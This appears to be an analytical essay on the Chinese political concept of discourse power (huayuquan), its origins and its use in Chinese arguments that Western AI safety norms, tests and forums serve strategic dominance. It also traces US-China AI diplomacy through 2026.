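# Discourse power (huayuquan) and the contest over who defines global AI safety norms

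## Background: the rules in dispute and the Chinese voices in the debate

Discourse power (话语权, *huayuquan*) is a Chinese political term for the ability, or the right, to set the terms in which people discuss and judge an issue. Many Chinese analysts now apply it to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments still disagree about which harms count as AI safety risks, which AI models the rules should cover, who should test those models, and where countries should settle these questions. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Global AI governance: present state and opportunities", 2026) that countries have moved past debating whether to govern AI and are now contesting who defines the rules and how to enforce them.

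If governments treat loss of human control as the top risk, they will concentrate on testing and limiting the most powerful models, which American and Chinese companies build. Ranking unequal access first will lead them to put more effort into training programmes, cheap models and shared computing power, which China hopes to supply on a large scale. Xue recommends using Chinese open-source models' lead in worldwide downloads as a basis for international training programmes.

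The two lists overlap. Xue also wants countries to work together to keep AI out of the design of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to protect critical infrastructure from AI attacks and to prevent loss of control. Many Western safety researchers would endorse all three goals. Much of the dispute is therefore about priorities, definitions and authority, and it depends on a few technical terms.

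### Models, compute, evaluations and standards

A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, program, translate and plan, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. The frontier moves every few months, so anyone writing a rule for frontier models must also specify how to identify them. Xue's example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find serious software vulnerabilities on a large scale without human help.

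**Training compute** is one possible way of telling. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For today's language models a common estimate is:

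training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure appeals to regulators because they can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But it measures what goes into a model, and two models with the same figure can differ a good deal in what they can do.

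Compute is also politically loaded, because it comes from chips and the United States restricts which chips China may buy. Chinese readers of a safety rule written in FLOP therefore already know FLOP as something Washington restricts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported remarks on these restrictions by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, this time to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

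A **safety evaluation** is a structured test of whether a model can, or will, do something harmful. Testers might ask it for help with a pathogen, set it to break into a practice computer network, or try to talk it out of its refusals. They then compare the results with a limit chosen beforehand. The testers have to decide which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and what score is acceptable. Somebody also has to decide whether the developer, a government institute or an outside laboratory runs the tests. Xue complains that the major countries each have their own risk frameworks and test procedures, with no arrangement for recognising one another's results, which means nobody can check one country's verdict on a model against another's.

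Washington has shown some interest in the same problem. Before the November 2026 meeting of the two presidents, Bessent expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a much smaller step than accepting each other's test results.

A **technical standard** is a published specification that lets different people do the same thing in the same way. It may define a term, set out the steps of a test or list what a company must do to manage a risk. Committees of experts write standards in national bodies or international ones such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most standards are voluntary at first but gain force when a law refers to them or a large customer insists on them. Xue would leave testing standards mainly to ISO and national research institutes, but points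 out that somebody must still work out how the United Nations would recognise an ISO test. Xue expects that dividing the work without such links between bodies would make the present fragmentation worse.

### Where governments have met

A series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023. China began issuing its own proposals at almost the same time. The United Nations (UN) followed, as did the US and Chinese presidents.

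- **18 October 2023:** Xi Jinping announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum.
- **November 2023:** Britain holds the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China attends and signs the declaration.
- **May 2024:** South Korea and Britain host the second summit, in Seoul, where a group of governments agrees to link their AI safety institutes (state bodies that study and test models).
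- **November 2024:** The network of safety institutes meets for the first time, in San Francisco, without China.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris. China signs the closing statement, and the United States and Britain decline.
- **July 2025:** China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
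- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit, and 89 countries and two international organisations sign its declaration.
- **13–15 May 2026:** Donald Trump visits China and agrees with Xi to open a government dialogue on AI.
- **6 July 2026:** The UN Global Dialogue holds its first session, in Geneva.
- **16 July 2026:** In Shanghai, 29 countries sign the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China proposed.
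- **23–25 September 2026:** Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents.
- **19 November 2026:** Xi and Trump meet again, in Shenzhen.

The choice of forum matters because membership and voting differ. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, found it striking that China released its 2023 Initiative two weeks before the British summit. In the Initiative, China asked for talks on international AI institutions to take place within the UN. Huang attributed this preference to the number of developing countries in the UN, which gives them far more say there than in the G7 or the OECD, whose members are mostly rich states. Beijing has kept to this position. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun again called for the UN to play a central role and, in the same answer, offered to keep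 talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, observed that the summit hosts in Paris and India turned from safety towards development, innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI Safety Institutes. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the West uses AI safety to hold China back, since Western governments have been talking about it less. But Xue argues that the technologically leading states loosen the rules for their own companies while using the language of governance and "national security"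 to justify blocking technology to others. The two complaints can both be true, because safety tests and export controls are different instruments, so readers need to check which of the two each Chinese author is criticising.

The direct talks between Washington and Beijing moved fastest in 2026. CSIS, an American think tank, expected the May summit to be the first of four meetings that year in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). The fourth is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* noted that the presidents agreed in May to start a dialogue. Officials held the first round in September, within the existing trade talks.

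CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the Washington summit that followed, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two governments had agreed to warn each other about dangerous incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

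The American and Chinese governments did not use the same name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to adopt the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two official texts together. They match almost phrase for phrase, but the American one has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one an "AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also used "AI" throughout. The difference is minor because no test or limit depends on it, but it shows that a reader should check both governments' versions before reporting what they agreed.

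### Chinese sources and what they can show

"China says" can refer to a president, a ministry, a newspaper columnist or a professor, and these carry very different weight.

Speeches by Xi Jinping and official accounts of his meetings have the most authority. Officials, editors and scholars take their wording from these texts, so they are the best evidence of the approved line. They are also general and record what Beijing wants on paper. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the account of the Shenzhen meeting by Xinhua, the state news agency. In it, Xi asks both countries to guard against the security risks of AI (the Chinese word, *anquan*, also means safety) and to keep AI under human control. Bessent reported a more specific agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, which Xinhua's account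 doesn't mention. The difference doesn't prove that either side misreported the meeting, but Xinhua's text alone cannot establish that China made the promise.

Ministry statements are also official positions, and they are usually short. In July 2026 Lin Jian of the Foreign Ministry answered a question about AI talks by affirming that China was willing to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. Such an answer shows that China is open to talks and very little else. Ministries occasionally provide specific facts. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Commerce Ministry spokesman had disclosed that the first AI dialogue took place within the trade talks.

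The best-known Party journal is *Qiushi*, which the Communist Party's Central Committee publishes to explain doctrine to its officials. It prints leaders' speeches alongside signed essays. Careful editors vet the essays, so they show what the Party is willing to have its officials read, and sometimes where thinking is heading. An essay's weight still depends heavily on who signed it.

State newspapers need more careful reading because they mix official news with opinion. *Global Times* is a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the group behind *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. Its report *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) carried Lin's bland answer and, below it, a link to an opinion piece on whether Washington would keep trying to build walls. At about the same time, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were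 claiming that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, a claim Lin did not make. An editorial in a state-owned tabloid is not policy, but it does show which arguments the authorities are content to see in print.

State-linked think tanks range from institutes inside the government, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology under the industry ministry, to centres at public universities. The government institutes may help to draft rules, and their papers can give early notice of them. University centres mostly interpret and promote policy. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan, for example, credited the May summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. The same centre produced the report by Yao and colleagues for a forum at the World AI Conference. That report is useful on dates and institutions,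 but it takes China's Action Plan as its starting point and presents China as a provider of public goods. Its praise for Chinese diplomacy is therefore weak evidence that the diplomacy works.

Individual scholars often supply the most developed arguments, but they write within political limits. They work at institutions under Party supervision, and openly attacking the leadership's position can end a career. Xue's article suggests how much criticism is possible. It sharply criticizes the United States and the European Union, and it openly doubts whether the UN has the resources or speed to put principles into practice, even though the Foreign Ministry emphasizes the UN. It expresses only approval of Xi's proposals. When a Chinese scholar agrees with official policy, it is hard to tell conviction from prudence, so disagreements over detail and priority are usually more informative.

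Companies and technology media have weaker ties to the state and stronger commercial interests. A firm that gives its models away has a commercial reason to dislike rules that would make it responsible for what users do with them. Technology media follow foreign AI news closely and can show how Chinese practitioners react to a Western proposal, though they also need readers and advertisers.

None of these texts measures how common a view is. Asia Times cited state media and commentators, then wrote of a "Chinese consensus" that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Such sources can show that an argument circulates and that censors allow it, but it would take surveys or interviews to find out how many Chinese officials, engineers or ordinary citizens believe it.

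## What discourse power means, and how it differs from soft power and propaganda

Presidents, professors and car executives all use the term *huayuquan*, but they do not always mean the same thing by it, partly because its last syllable is ambiguous. *Huayu* (话语) means speech or, in academic Chinese, discourse, which is a way of talking about a subject with its own vocabulary, assumptions and recognised experts. *Quan* (权) can be short for 权利, a right, or 权力, power. Both words are pronounced *quánlì* in Mandarin, and 话语权 does not show which is meant. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), an entry in a Stanford University glossary, gives "discourse power" and "the right to speak" as the two most common translations.

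### A right to speak or the power to prevail

Suppose an international committee has to define a "serious AI incident". A country that claims the right to speak wants a seat, a vote and time to present its own draft. The committee can grant all of this to every member and still adopt another country's definition. A country that wants power needs the committee to adopt its draft instead of a rival's, because the adopted text determines which accidents governments must report.

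In 2017, Zhang Zhizhou, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, that the *quan* in *huayuquan* should be understood as "power" rather than "right". According to DigiChina, Zhang reasoned that China already has the freedom and legitimate channels to express itself abroad, but needs its words to have more effect. This argument is convincing for the UN, where China has a permanent Security Council seat and a veto. It is less convincing where China has no seat, as in the network of AI safety institutes.

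Li Kaisheng of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences took the opposite view in June 2021. In *给国际话语权注入中国内涵* ("Giving international discourse power a Chinese meaning"), Li asked translators to write "Discourse Right" or "Right to Speak". Li took "power" to mean a hierarchy in which one side controls the other, whereas China officially holds that all states are equal whatever their size. Li also worried that a country that openly demands "discourse power" lets critics accuse it of wanting to rule over what others say, while Western governments exercise that power but rarely claim it aloud.

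Two weeks later, in a longer essay for the Shanghai news site Xinmin (新民网, 2021), Li cited a speech Xi Jinping had just given on international communication. Xi asked for more influence, cultural appeal, likeability, persuasiveness and ability to guide world opinion. Li took this as proof that Beijing wants to express itself well and does not want to stand above others. But guiding world opinion goes beyond a right to speak. Li also conceded that China's greatest weakness is doing things well without being able to explain them. Equal airtime would not fix that, so Li's own diagnosis comes close to Zhang's.

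Official translators tend to choose softer words. Beijing Jiaotong University's *Word of the Week* (2021), a glossary of Party language on international communication, uses "international voice". In *The Concept of International Discourse Power in China's Foreign Policy Ideology* (2023), Leksyutina and You found that official Russian translations often use a phrase meaning "right to a voice". The Center for Strategic Translation, an American project that translates Party texts, found that Chinese dictionaries and scholars emphasise influence and control more than freedoms or entitlements. "Discourse power" is therefore the safer default in English, and "right to speak" fits when a speaker is asking for votes, offices or airtime.

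### From art criticism to the Politburo

The term originated outside foreign policy. One study that DigiChina cites dates its first academic uses to the late 1990s, but Leksyutina and You found one from 1994, in which Tao Dongfeng and Jin Yuanpu complained that critics of Chinese culture were producing criticism as a quick way to gain discourse power. Newspapers then applied the term to anything that seemed to give someone a say. Chen's *Discourse Power*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of political terms, cites a 2000 *People's Daily* commentary on the weak position of Asian art and a 2003 Xinhua report on carmakers.

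Ruan Jianping brought the concept of discourse power into the study of international relations in 2003. Ruan reasoned that an international order lasts only if other countries accept the values behind it. Great powers therefore describe their own interests as those of "all mankind", and poorer states find it hard to object because they lack the strength to offer an alternative.

Academic use of the term rose quickly from 2004. That year, a *People's Daily* report on Alhurra, a new US-government-funded Arabic television channel, complained that the United States had monopolised much of the discourse power in international news. In November 2006, Li Changchun, then a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, urged writers and artists to contend for international discourse power. Leksyutina and You date the term's official use from then.

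Discourse power became an urgent concern for China in 2008, when foreign governments and media criticised its human rights record after unrest in Tibet. Chinese officials and communication scholars increasingly blamed the criticism on China's weak discourse power. Cheng Manli of Peking University, whom Chen quotes, wrote that April that China had to escape "the passive position of being left to judgment". This diagnosis turned a dispute about what had happened in Tibet into one about who was entitled to judge it, which evidence about Tibet could not settle.

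A document from the Sixth Plenum (a full meeting) of the Party's Central Committee in October 2011 listed discourse power among the means of promoting Chinese culture abroad. DigiChina found no earlier government document that used the term. Xi took it up soon after becoming leader. At a national propaganda conference, dated 19–20 August 2013 in a 2017 compilation of his speeches on ideology, he asked officials to tell China's story well and strengthen the country's discourse power. He said that Western media controlled world opinion and that "the West is strong and we are weak" (西强我弱).

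At a Politburo study session on the subject on 31 May 2021, Xi called for discourse power that "matches" China's comprehensive national power, the Chinese term for a country's combined economic, military, technological and other strength. He repeated the demand at the Party congress in 2022. Scholars had followed their leaders in taking up the subject. Leksyutina and You found that Chinese articles on international discourse power rose from a few dozen a year in the early 2000s to more than 100 a year from 2012, and to 576 in 2022.

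Two studies try to explain this growth. The political scientist Wang Hung-jen (2015), whose findings DigiChina summarises, traced the term through Chinese academic papers from 1978 to 2012. Around 2004 and 2005, many authors used it to discuss China's entry into international society. By 2007 and 2008, they were writing more about soft power and how to build a positive national image. Wang interpreted the change as a wish to be recognised as the equal of the United States.

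In *China's Rise and Its Discursive Power Strategy* (2016), Kejin Zhao of Tsinghua University drew on documents and interviews with scholars and concluded that the Communist Party had sought discourse power since its founding in 1921. Zhao rejected the usual explanation that China simply wanted a bigger say as it grew richer. The Party insisted on making its own decisions within the Soviet-led Communist International in 1935, developed Mao's thought as its own version of Marxism, and later fought Moscow over what Marxism meant. After 1978, while Deng Xiaoping concentrated on growth and avoided foreign quarrels, the Party's leaders restrained their pursuit of discourse power but did not abandon it.

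Zhao's history shows that the Party has long been concerned with doctrinal independence, but not that the concept of *huayuquan* is old. Nobody at the 1935 meeting used the word, which Zhao applies retrospectively. Zhao also dates the change in foreign policy to about 2009 and attributes it to China's rapid economic rise, which relies on much of the explanation Zhao rejected. The two accounts are more compatible than Zhao allows. The Party's past helps explain why its leaders found the idea appealing, and China's growth and the criticism of 2008 help explain when they adopted it.

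### What Chinese authors took from Foucault, and what they changed

Much of the theory comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He argued that a discourse both describes a subject and determines what can be an object of knowledge, who qualifies to speak about it and which statements count as true. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists, for example, sorted people by diagnosis. Courts and asylums acted on the diagnoses, and psychiatrists then drew on the inmates' behaviour as further material. Patients had no standing to dispute a diagnosis, since their disagreement could be treated as a symptom.

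Zhao builds on this by dividing discourse power into three elements. "Power facts" are a country's actual ability to uphold or overturn an order. "Shared rules" are the rules that different groups accept, especially those that decide who gets resources first. "Social practice" is the daily activity that connects the two. A country with a huge market may write a rule for imported toys, but by Zhao's account it gains discourse power only when foreign factories follow that rule.

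Zhao calls this "relational" power, which is faithful to Foucault. Most Chinese writing on foreign policy, however, treats the state as the owner of discourse power, an idea Foucault would have resisted. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he denied that anyone can acquire or hold power like a possession. He argued that people exercise it from countless points, as doctors do over patients or teachers over pupils, with no headquarters directing them.

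Xi's demand that discourse power match national strength makes sense only if a state can own discourse power, and so can have too little of it, accumulate it, and compare how much it has with its economic output. In Foucault's version, discourse power isn't something a state owns, so there is no national amount to measure.

The change also brings in intention. In Foucault's account, psychiatrists' ordinary routines produced the effect without anyone having to plan it. A state that owns a power presumably uses it for a purpose, and the Center for Strategic Translation describes Chinese discussions in which "human rights" and "universal values" are instruments for justifying American dominance and weakening America's enemies. Anyone who makes this claim, or reads Western AI safety rules in the same way, has to show purpose as well as benefit.

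Marxism probably made the change easier. Mao, following Marx and Lenin, denied that ideas could be debated in any neutral space and tied every idea to the interests of those who proposed it. Later authors have added other theories that rank countries. In *试析大国崛起中的中国话语权建构* ("On building China's discourse power as it rises"), Wang Lu and Wu Qian (2017) accused Western countries of using discourse to contain China and recommended building up hard power to raise soft power. In *"一带一路"倡议下中国国际合作话语权的提升* ("Raising China's discourse power in international cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative"), Zhang Chi (2024) borrowed from dependency theory, which explains poverty in developing countries by their dependence on rich ones. Zhang Chi sees a similar "discourse dependency" in developing countries' reliance on the West for theories, values and channels of communication.

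A few Chinese scholars stayed closer to the French original. Liu Yongtao (2007), in *理解含义* ("Understanding meaning"), emphasised that words have unstable, layered and disputable meanings, and described international politics as a contest over meaning as well as material strength. On this view, neither Washington nor Beijing could ever permanently control the meaning of a word such as "safety". But the state-centred version suits government advisers because it treats discourse power as something a state can increase.

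### Institutional discourse power and technical standards

In October 2015 another plenum of the Central Committee called for China to raise its *institutional* discourse power (制度性话语权) in global economic governance. A country exercises this kind of discourse power through the rules, standards, votes and offices of international bodies. At the International Monetary Fund, for example, the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States holds about 16 per cent. Washington can therefore block a reform without persuading anybody that it is bad.

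In *增强中国在国际规则制定中的话语权* ("Strengthening China's discourse power in the making of international rules"), Zhang Zhizhou (2017) extended the plenum's demand beyond economics to security, health, the environment and other fields. Zhang's definition of institutions included both formal bodies with written agreements and unwritten customs that states feel bound to follow, with rules at the core of both. China joined most existing organisations after Western countries had written the rules, so it usually had to accept them as a condition of joining. Zhang wanted China to concentrate on fields where the rules were still immature, with cyberspace as the priority.

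According to Li Qiang, another scholar whom Leksyutina and You discuss, a country gets this kind of power by helping to design an institution and then writing its preferences into the membership conditions, voting weights and wording of the rules. China, for example, got its phrase "three evil forces" (terrorism, separatism and extremism) into the documents of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body it co-founded. Leksyutina and You judge that this helped to legitimise abroad what Beijing presents as its fight against Uyghur terrorism. A member government that signs a text pairing separatism with terrorism will find it awkward to defend a separatist later.

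Technical committees work in a similar way, and Chinese writers saw this early. The first known reference to *international* discourse power, from 2001, was in a discussion of standards for electronic commerce. In 2016 Wang Xiujun, then deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told the national committee on information security standards that "whoever sets standards has discourse power". The committee that writes a security test decides what buyers will mean by a secure product. A company whose product fails the test may have good technical reasons to call it secure, but it has to convince customers who have already seen the result.

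The regulator's own white paper on cloud computing that year used the term more loosely. It predicted that innovation in data-centre equipment would increase China's discourse power in the information technology industry. Here the term referred more to market position and self-reliance than to setting definitions. Both uses have since spread through Chinese writing about technology. According to DigiChina, discussions of China's role in international AI standards use the term both for taking part in setting standards and for the influence that comes with it.

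### Soft power, propaganda and other near relations

The American political scientist Joseph Nye introduced **soft power** as the ability to get what one wants through attraction instead of force or payment. Chinese authors often treat discourse power as a form of soft power, and Kania (2018), in *The Right to Speak*, granted that "soft power with Chinese characteristics" is a tolerable first approximation. But attraction is only one way to set terms. An exporter who dislikes a country may still label goods by that country's definitions to sell there. Zhao makes the reverse point that foreigners can know and enjoy a country's culture without adopting any of its political ideas. Someone has to turn the goodwill into influence through diplomacy, trade or other contacts. Kania likewise thought discourse power went beyond good publicity and included a practical capacity to change how the international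 order works.

**Propaganda** is an activity, the organised spreading of messages that serve a cause, whereas discourse power is an ability. A government can produce a great deal of propaganda and gain little discourse power. Zhao's example is American broadcasting to the Middle East, which expanded after 2001 while anti-American feeling in the region rose. Inside China the two are harder to separate. Cao Jianwen, an editor at the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, describes the struggle for discourse power as essentially a struggle over ideology, and propaganda officials have much of the responsibility for it. Kania found that a 2013 Chinese military textbook also links discourse power to the combined use of public-opinion, psychological and legal warfare.

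**Agenda-setting**, or deciding which questions people discuss, is one part of discourse power. A government may persuade a summit to discuss dangerous AI models, but if another government writes the definition of "dangerous", that second government determines how everyone will judge the answers.

The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used **hegemony** for the rule of a class that governs largely by consent, because schools, churches and newspapers have made its view of the world seem like common sense. Chinese scholars often name him as a founder of discourse-power theory. Discourse power is narrower than hegemony in one way, since a country can hold it in a single industry or committee without shaping anyone's common sense. Chinese writers also use "hegemony" differently from Gramsci, nearly always attributing "discourse hegemony" (话语霸权) to the West and describing "discourse power" as something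 China needs. A reader can test this choice of words by swapping the countries and checking whether the description of the conduct still holds.

**Norm entrepreneurship** means campaigning for a new standard of behaviour until enough states adopt it. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described the process in 1998. Campaigners first persuade a critical mass of governments, others then follow to avoid looking bad, and eventually people take the norm for granted. The campaign to ban landmines is a standard example. Such campaigners often have few resources and may succeed only once, whereas discourse power is a lasting ability to get new norms adopted.

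### A carmaker, a UN vote and a benchmark

Three cases show how discourse power, soft power and propaganda differ. The third involves a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score and compare AI models.

| Concept | A carmaker masters a key technology | A state wins a UN vote on wording | Everyone adopts a laboratory's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse power | Only if others have to use its specifications or tests | Yes, the institutional kind | Yes, though perhaps not a state's |
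| Soft power | A little, through prestige | Possibly; bargains also win votes | Not necessary |
| Propaganda | No | Useful before and after the vote | No |
| Agenda-setting | No | Yes, if the state also put the issue forward | Yes, for researchers |
| Gramsci's hegemony | No | Only if the wording becomes common sense | Close, once people forget other measures |
| Norm entrepreneurship | No | Yes, if the wording sets a new standard of conduct | Only if the scores come to govern conduct |

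In 2020 a vice-president of the Chinese carmaker Geely told Xinhua that carmakers had to master key technologies, and that "only then will we achieve discourse power". The executive seems to have meant simply that a company with its own technology has a say in its industry. This everyday sense is common. DigiChina also quotes a manager at an aircraft maintenance company who had "earned the right to speak" by inventing a way to renovate cabins. Setting the terms for others goes further. A carmaker that builds a better battery can charge more for its cars or refuse to license the design, which is ordinary market power. It begins to set the terms for others when regulators copy its fire test into law or rivals adopt its charging plug.

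Winning a vote on wording may be weaker evidence of discourse power than it appears. In March 2017 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution on Afghanistan that included the phrase "community of shared future for mankind", Xi's formula for a better international order. Leksyutina and You report that Chinese experts treat such mentions as international recognition of the idea. But the Council's members were voting to renew a UN mission, and some may have accepted the phrase because it required nothing of them. It would be stronger evidence if governments used the phrase in their own documents without China asking them to, or changed a policy because of it.

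Developers adopt the benchmark without a vote or a campaign, because their competitors report scores on it and customers ask for them. They then train their models to do well on its tasks, and abilities or dangers that it leaves out get less attention. Foucault would have recognised this sort of power, which works through routine and doesn't depend on anyone admiring the laboratory.

It is less clear who holds this power. Zhang Ji and Fang Jiongsheng (2018), in *中国外交安全智库国际话语权分析* ("An analysis of the international discourse power of China's foreign and security policy think tanks"), treat think tanks as important builders of a country's discourse power because they influence governments at home and abroad and shape international agendas. The same reasoning could apply to a laboratory, but its government gains power of its own only if it can steer the work or benefits from the results. Without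 evidence of either, a popular American benchmark shows only the laboratory's influence.

### Whether the concept explains too much

If a battery, a UN resolution and a benchmark can all count as discourse power, it is hard to say what would not. An author could cite any Western success or Chinese setback as proof that the West has it and China lacks it. Zhao complained in 2016 that some Chinese proposals had already distorted the idea. Linguists wanted discourse power for the Chinese language, businesses over prices, and diplomats over political agendas. Others have narrowed the term. In *China's Discourse Power*, a talk for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, Dylan Loh defined it as the capacity to state policy positions with authority. That definition excludes the carmaker and the benchmark, along with much of what Chinese officials mean when they talk about standards.

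Discourse power is a broad concept, but it can still be useful if it has distinct parts. "Economic power" is a useful term even though it covers tariffs, loans and sanctions. Li Qiang separates institutional, moral and technological discourse power. Long Yu (2022), in *叙事·制度·学术* ("Narrative, institutions, scholarship"), divides the field into public opinion, institutions and academic work. Each kind works through a different channel and needs different evidence, such as voting records for institutions or citations for scholarship.

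This answer helps only those authors who say which kind of discourse power they mean and identify who set the term, what alternative it displaced and who then behaved differently. Their claims can then be tested. Long, for instance, calls influence over public opinion the foundation of discourse power and institutional power its core. If a country with a poor reputation abroad repeatedly got its technical standards adopted, that would count against Long's ordering.

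## The argument that Western AI safety framing serves dominance

Chinese analysts who apply discourse power to AI safety seldom lay out their reasoning step by step. Taken together, their texts from 2023 to 2026 amount to this argument:

1. Whoever defines a problem, and the tests for it, gains an advantage.
2. The United States, Britain and the EU supplied most of the vocabulary, tests and forums of AI safety.
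3. Those who supplied them want to keep a lead in the technology.
4. Rules made in this way cost latecomers more.
5. Definitions of AI safety are therefore moves in a contest, and other countries should treat them as such.

Different authors supply different steps, and some of them qualify a step that others take for granted.

### The authors behind each premise

Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi wrote in 2023 that the United States and Europe treat "soft rules" as a tool for building their own advantage. Soft rules are principles and codes of practice that no court enforces. The argument appears in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in the global security governance of AI"), a report for Tsinghua's strategy and security centre, CISS.

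Zhu and Su were writing about military AI. A UN meeting on weapons in July 2022 shows what they had in mind and illustrates premise 1. Ten countries with weak AI industries, including Argentina, wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The United States and its allies instead proposed a list of "good practices", which would shift the question from whether a weapon can kill without human control to whether its makers followed proper procedures from design to use. A country with large test ranges and many military lawyers can more easily show that they did.

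For premise 2, Zhu and Su looked at who belongs to which forum. The G7 countries, Australia and India were at the core of the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, a body that France and Canada had proposed. China and Russia took part only in the G20's AI principles, which came from the OECD, where China has no vote. The OECD published its principles in May 2019, and the G20 adopted them the following month.

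Premise 3 comes from Lu, Tian and colleagues' *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city government. In the English version, they wrote that developed countries see rule-making as a way to maintain "their dominant position" in technology and industry. The Chinese original uses a milder phrase, "position of advantage" (优势地位). In both versions, they accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise the leading role in making the rules.

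Lu and colleagues published their report a month before the Bletchley summit and used the summit as an example. In their view, Britain wanted an international AI regulator in London to control discourse power over the rules. Britain then invited China and founded a national institute with no regulatory power.

On premise 4, Lu and colleagues argued that most developing countries can only accept the standards that developed countries write. Gao Longxu's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* ("A preview of the meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes", 2024), also for CISS, described how this might happen. Gao expected Western governments to sort AI models into risk levels, each with its own safety and transparency duties. These governments would appear strict and responsible, while developers outside the West would face more procedures before they could build or use a frontier model. Whether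 actual rules have this effect depends on their thresholds and on which companies can afford to comply.

Feng Shuai, Xue Shikun and Ma Yiruo (2024), in *全球人工智能治理* ("Global AI governance"), came closest to stating the conclusion. They argued that the United States mainly seeks power, that the EU, Britain and India put security first, and that China, Japan and Russia put development first. Because no world government can enforce common rules, they expected every country to try to turn its own rules into international ones, until governance gradually changed "from an end into a means". This prediction also applies to China.

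Lu and colleagues concluded that China should propose its own rules and strive for *zhudaoquan* (主导权), the leading role. In the Chinese text, they use the same word for what they say the West is trying to monopolise.

The most recent and most official version of this argument is *为携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系贡献中国方案* ("Contributing a Chinese plan to a fair and reasonable global AI governance system"), a *People's Daily* essay by Wei Liang (2026), vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Wei wrote, without naming any countries, that "some countries monopolise discourse power" and so weaken the world's capacity for collective action. The essay explains a speech that Xi gave in July 2026 and closely follows its wording.

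These authors have professional ties, so their agreement is not independent corroboration. Feng contributed to the Shanghai report, and its lead author, Lu Chuanying, helped plan the journal issue in which Feng and colleagues published. Lu and Zhu were both outside fellows of Tsinghua's CISS. The authors' agreement shows that a fairly small circle of international relations specialists shares the argument.

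### Origin, motive and effect

The argument contains three claims that Chinese texts often conflate: Western institutions framed the issue (origin), they did so to gain an advantage (motive), and the resulting rules favour them (effect).

Origin is the easiest to check, because drafts have dates and authors, and forums have membership lists. But it also has innocent explanations. Zhu and Su themselves granted that the American armed forces write policies for new technology sooner than others because their technology is more advanced and they have more experience using it in combat.

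Motive is much harder to show. Zhu and Su noted that the White House first resisted the Global Partnership on AI, complaining that it would be too cautious and would duplicate the OECD's work. They wrote that Washington joined anyway because it would otherwise have lost the leading role in making rules within the Western camp, and because joining would let it misrepresent how China uses AI. They gave a source for the American objections but none for these motives. Memos or testimony from the officials who made the decision would support their claim. So would a pattern in which Washington backed safety rules that burdened foreign companies and dropped those that burdened its own.

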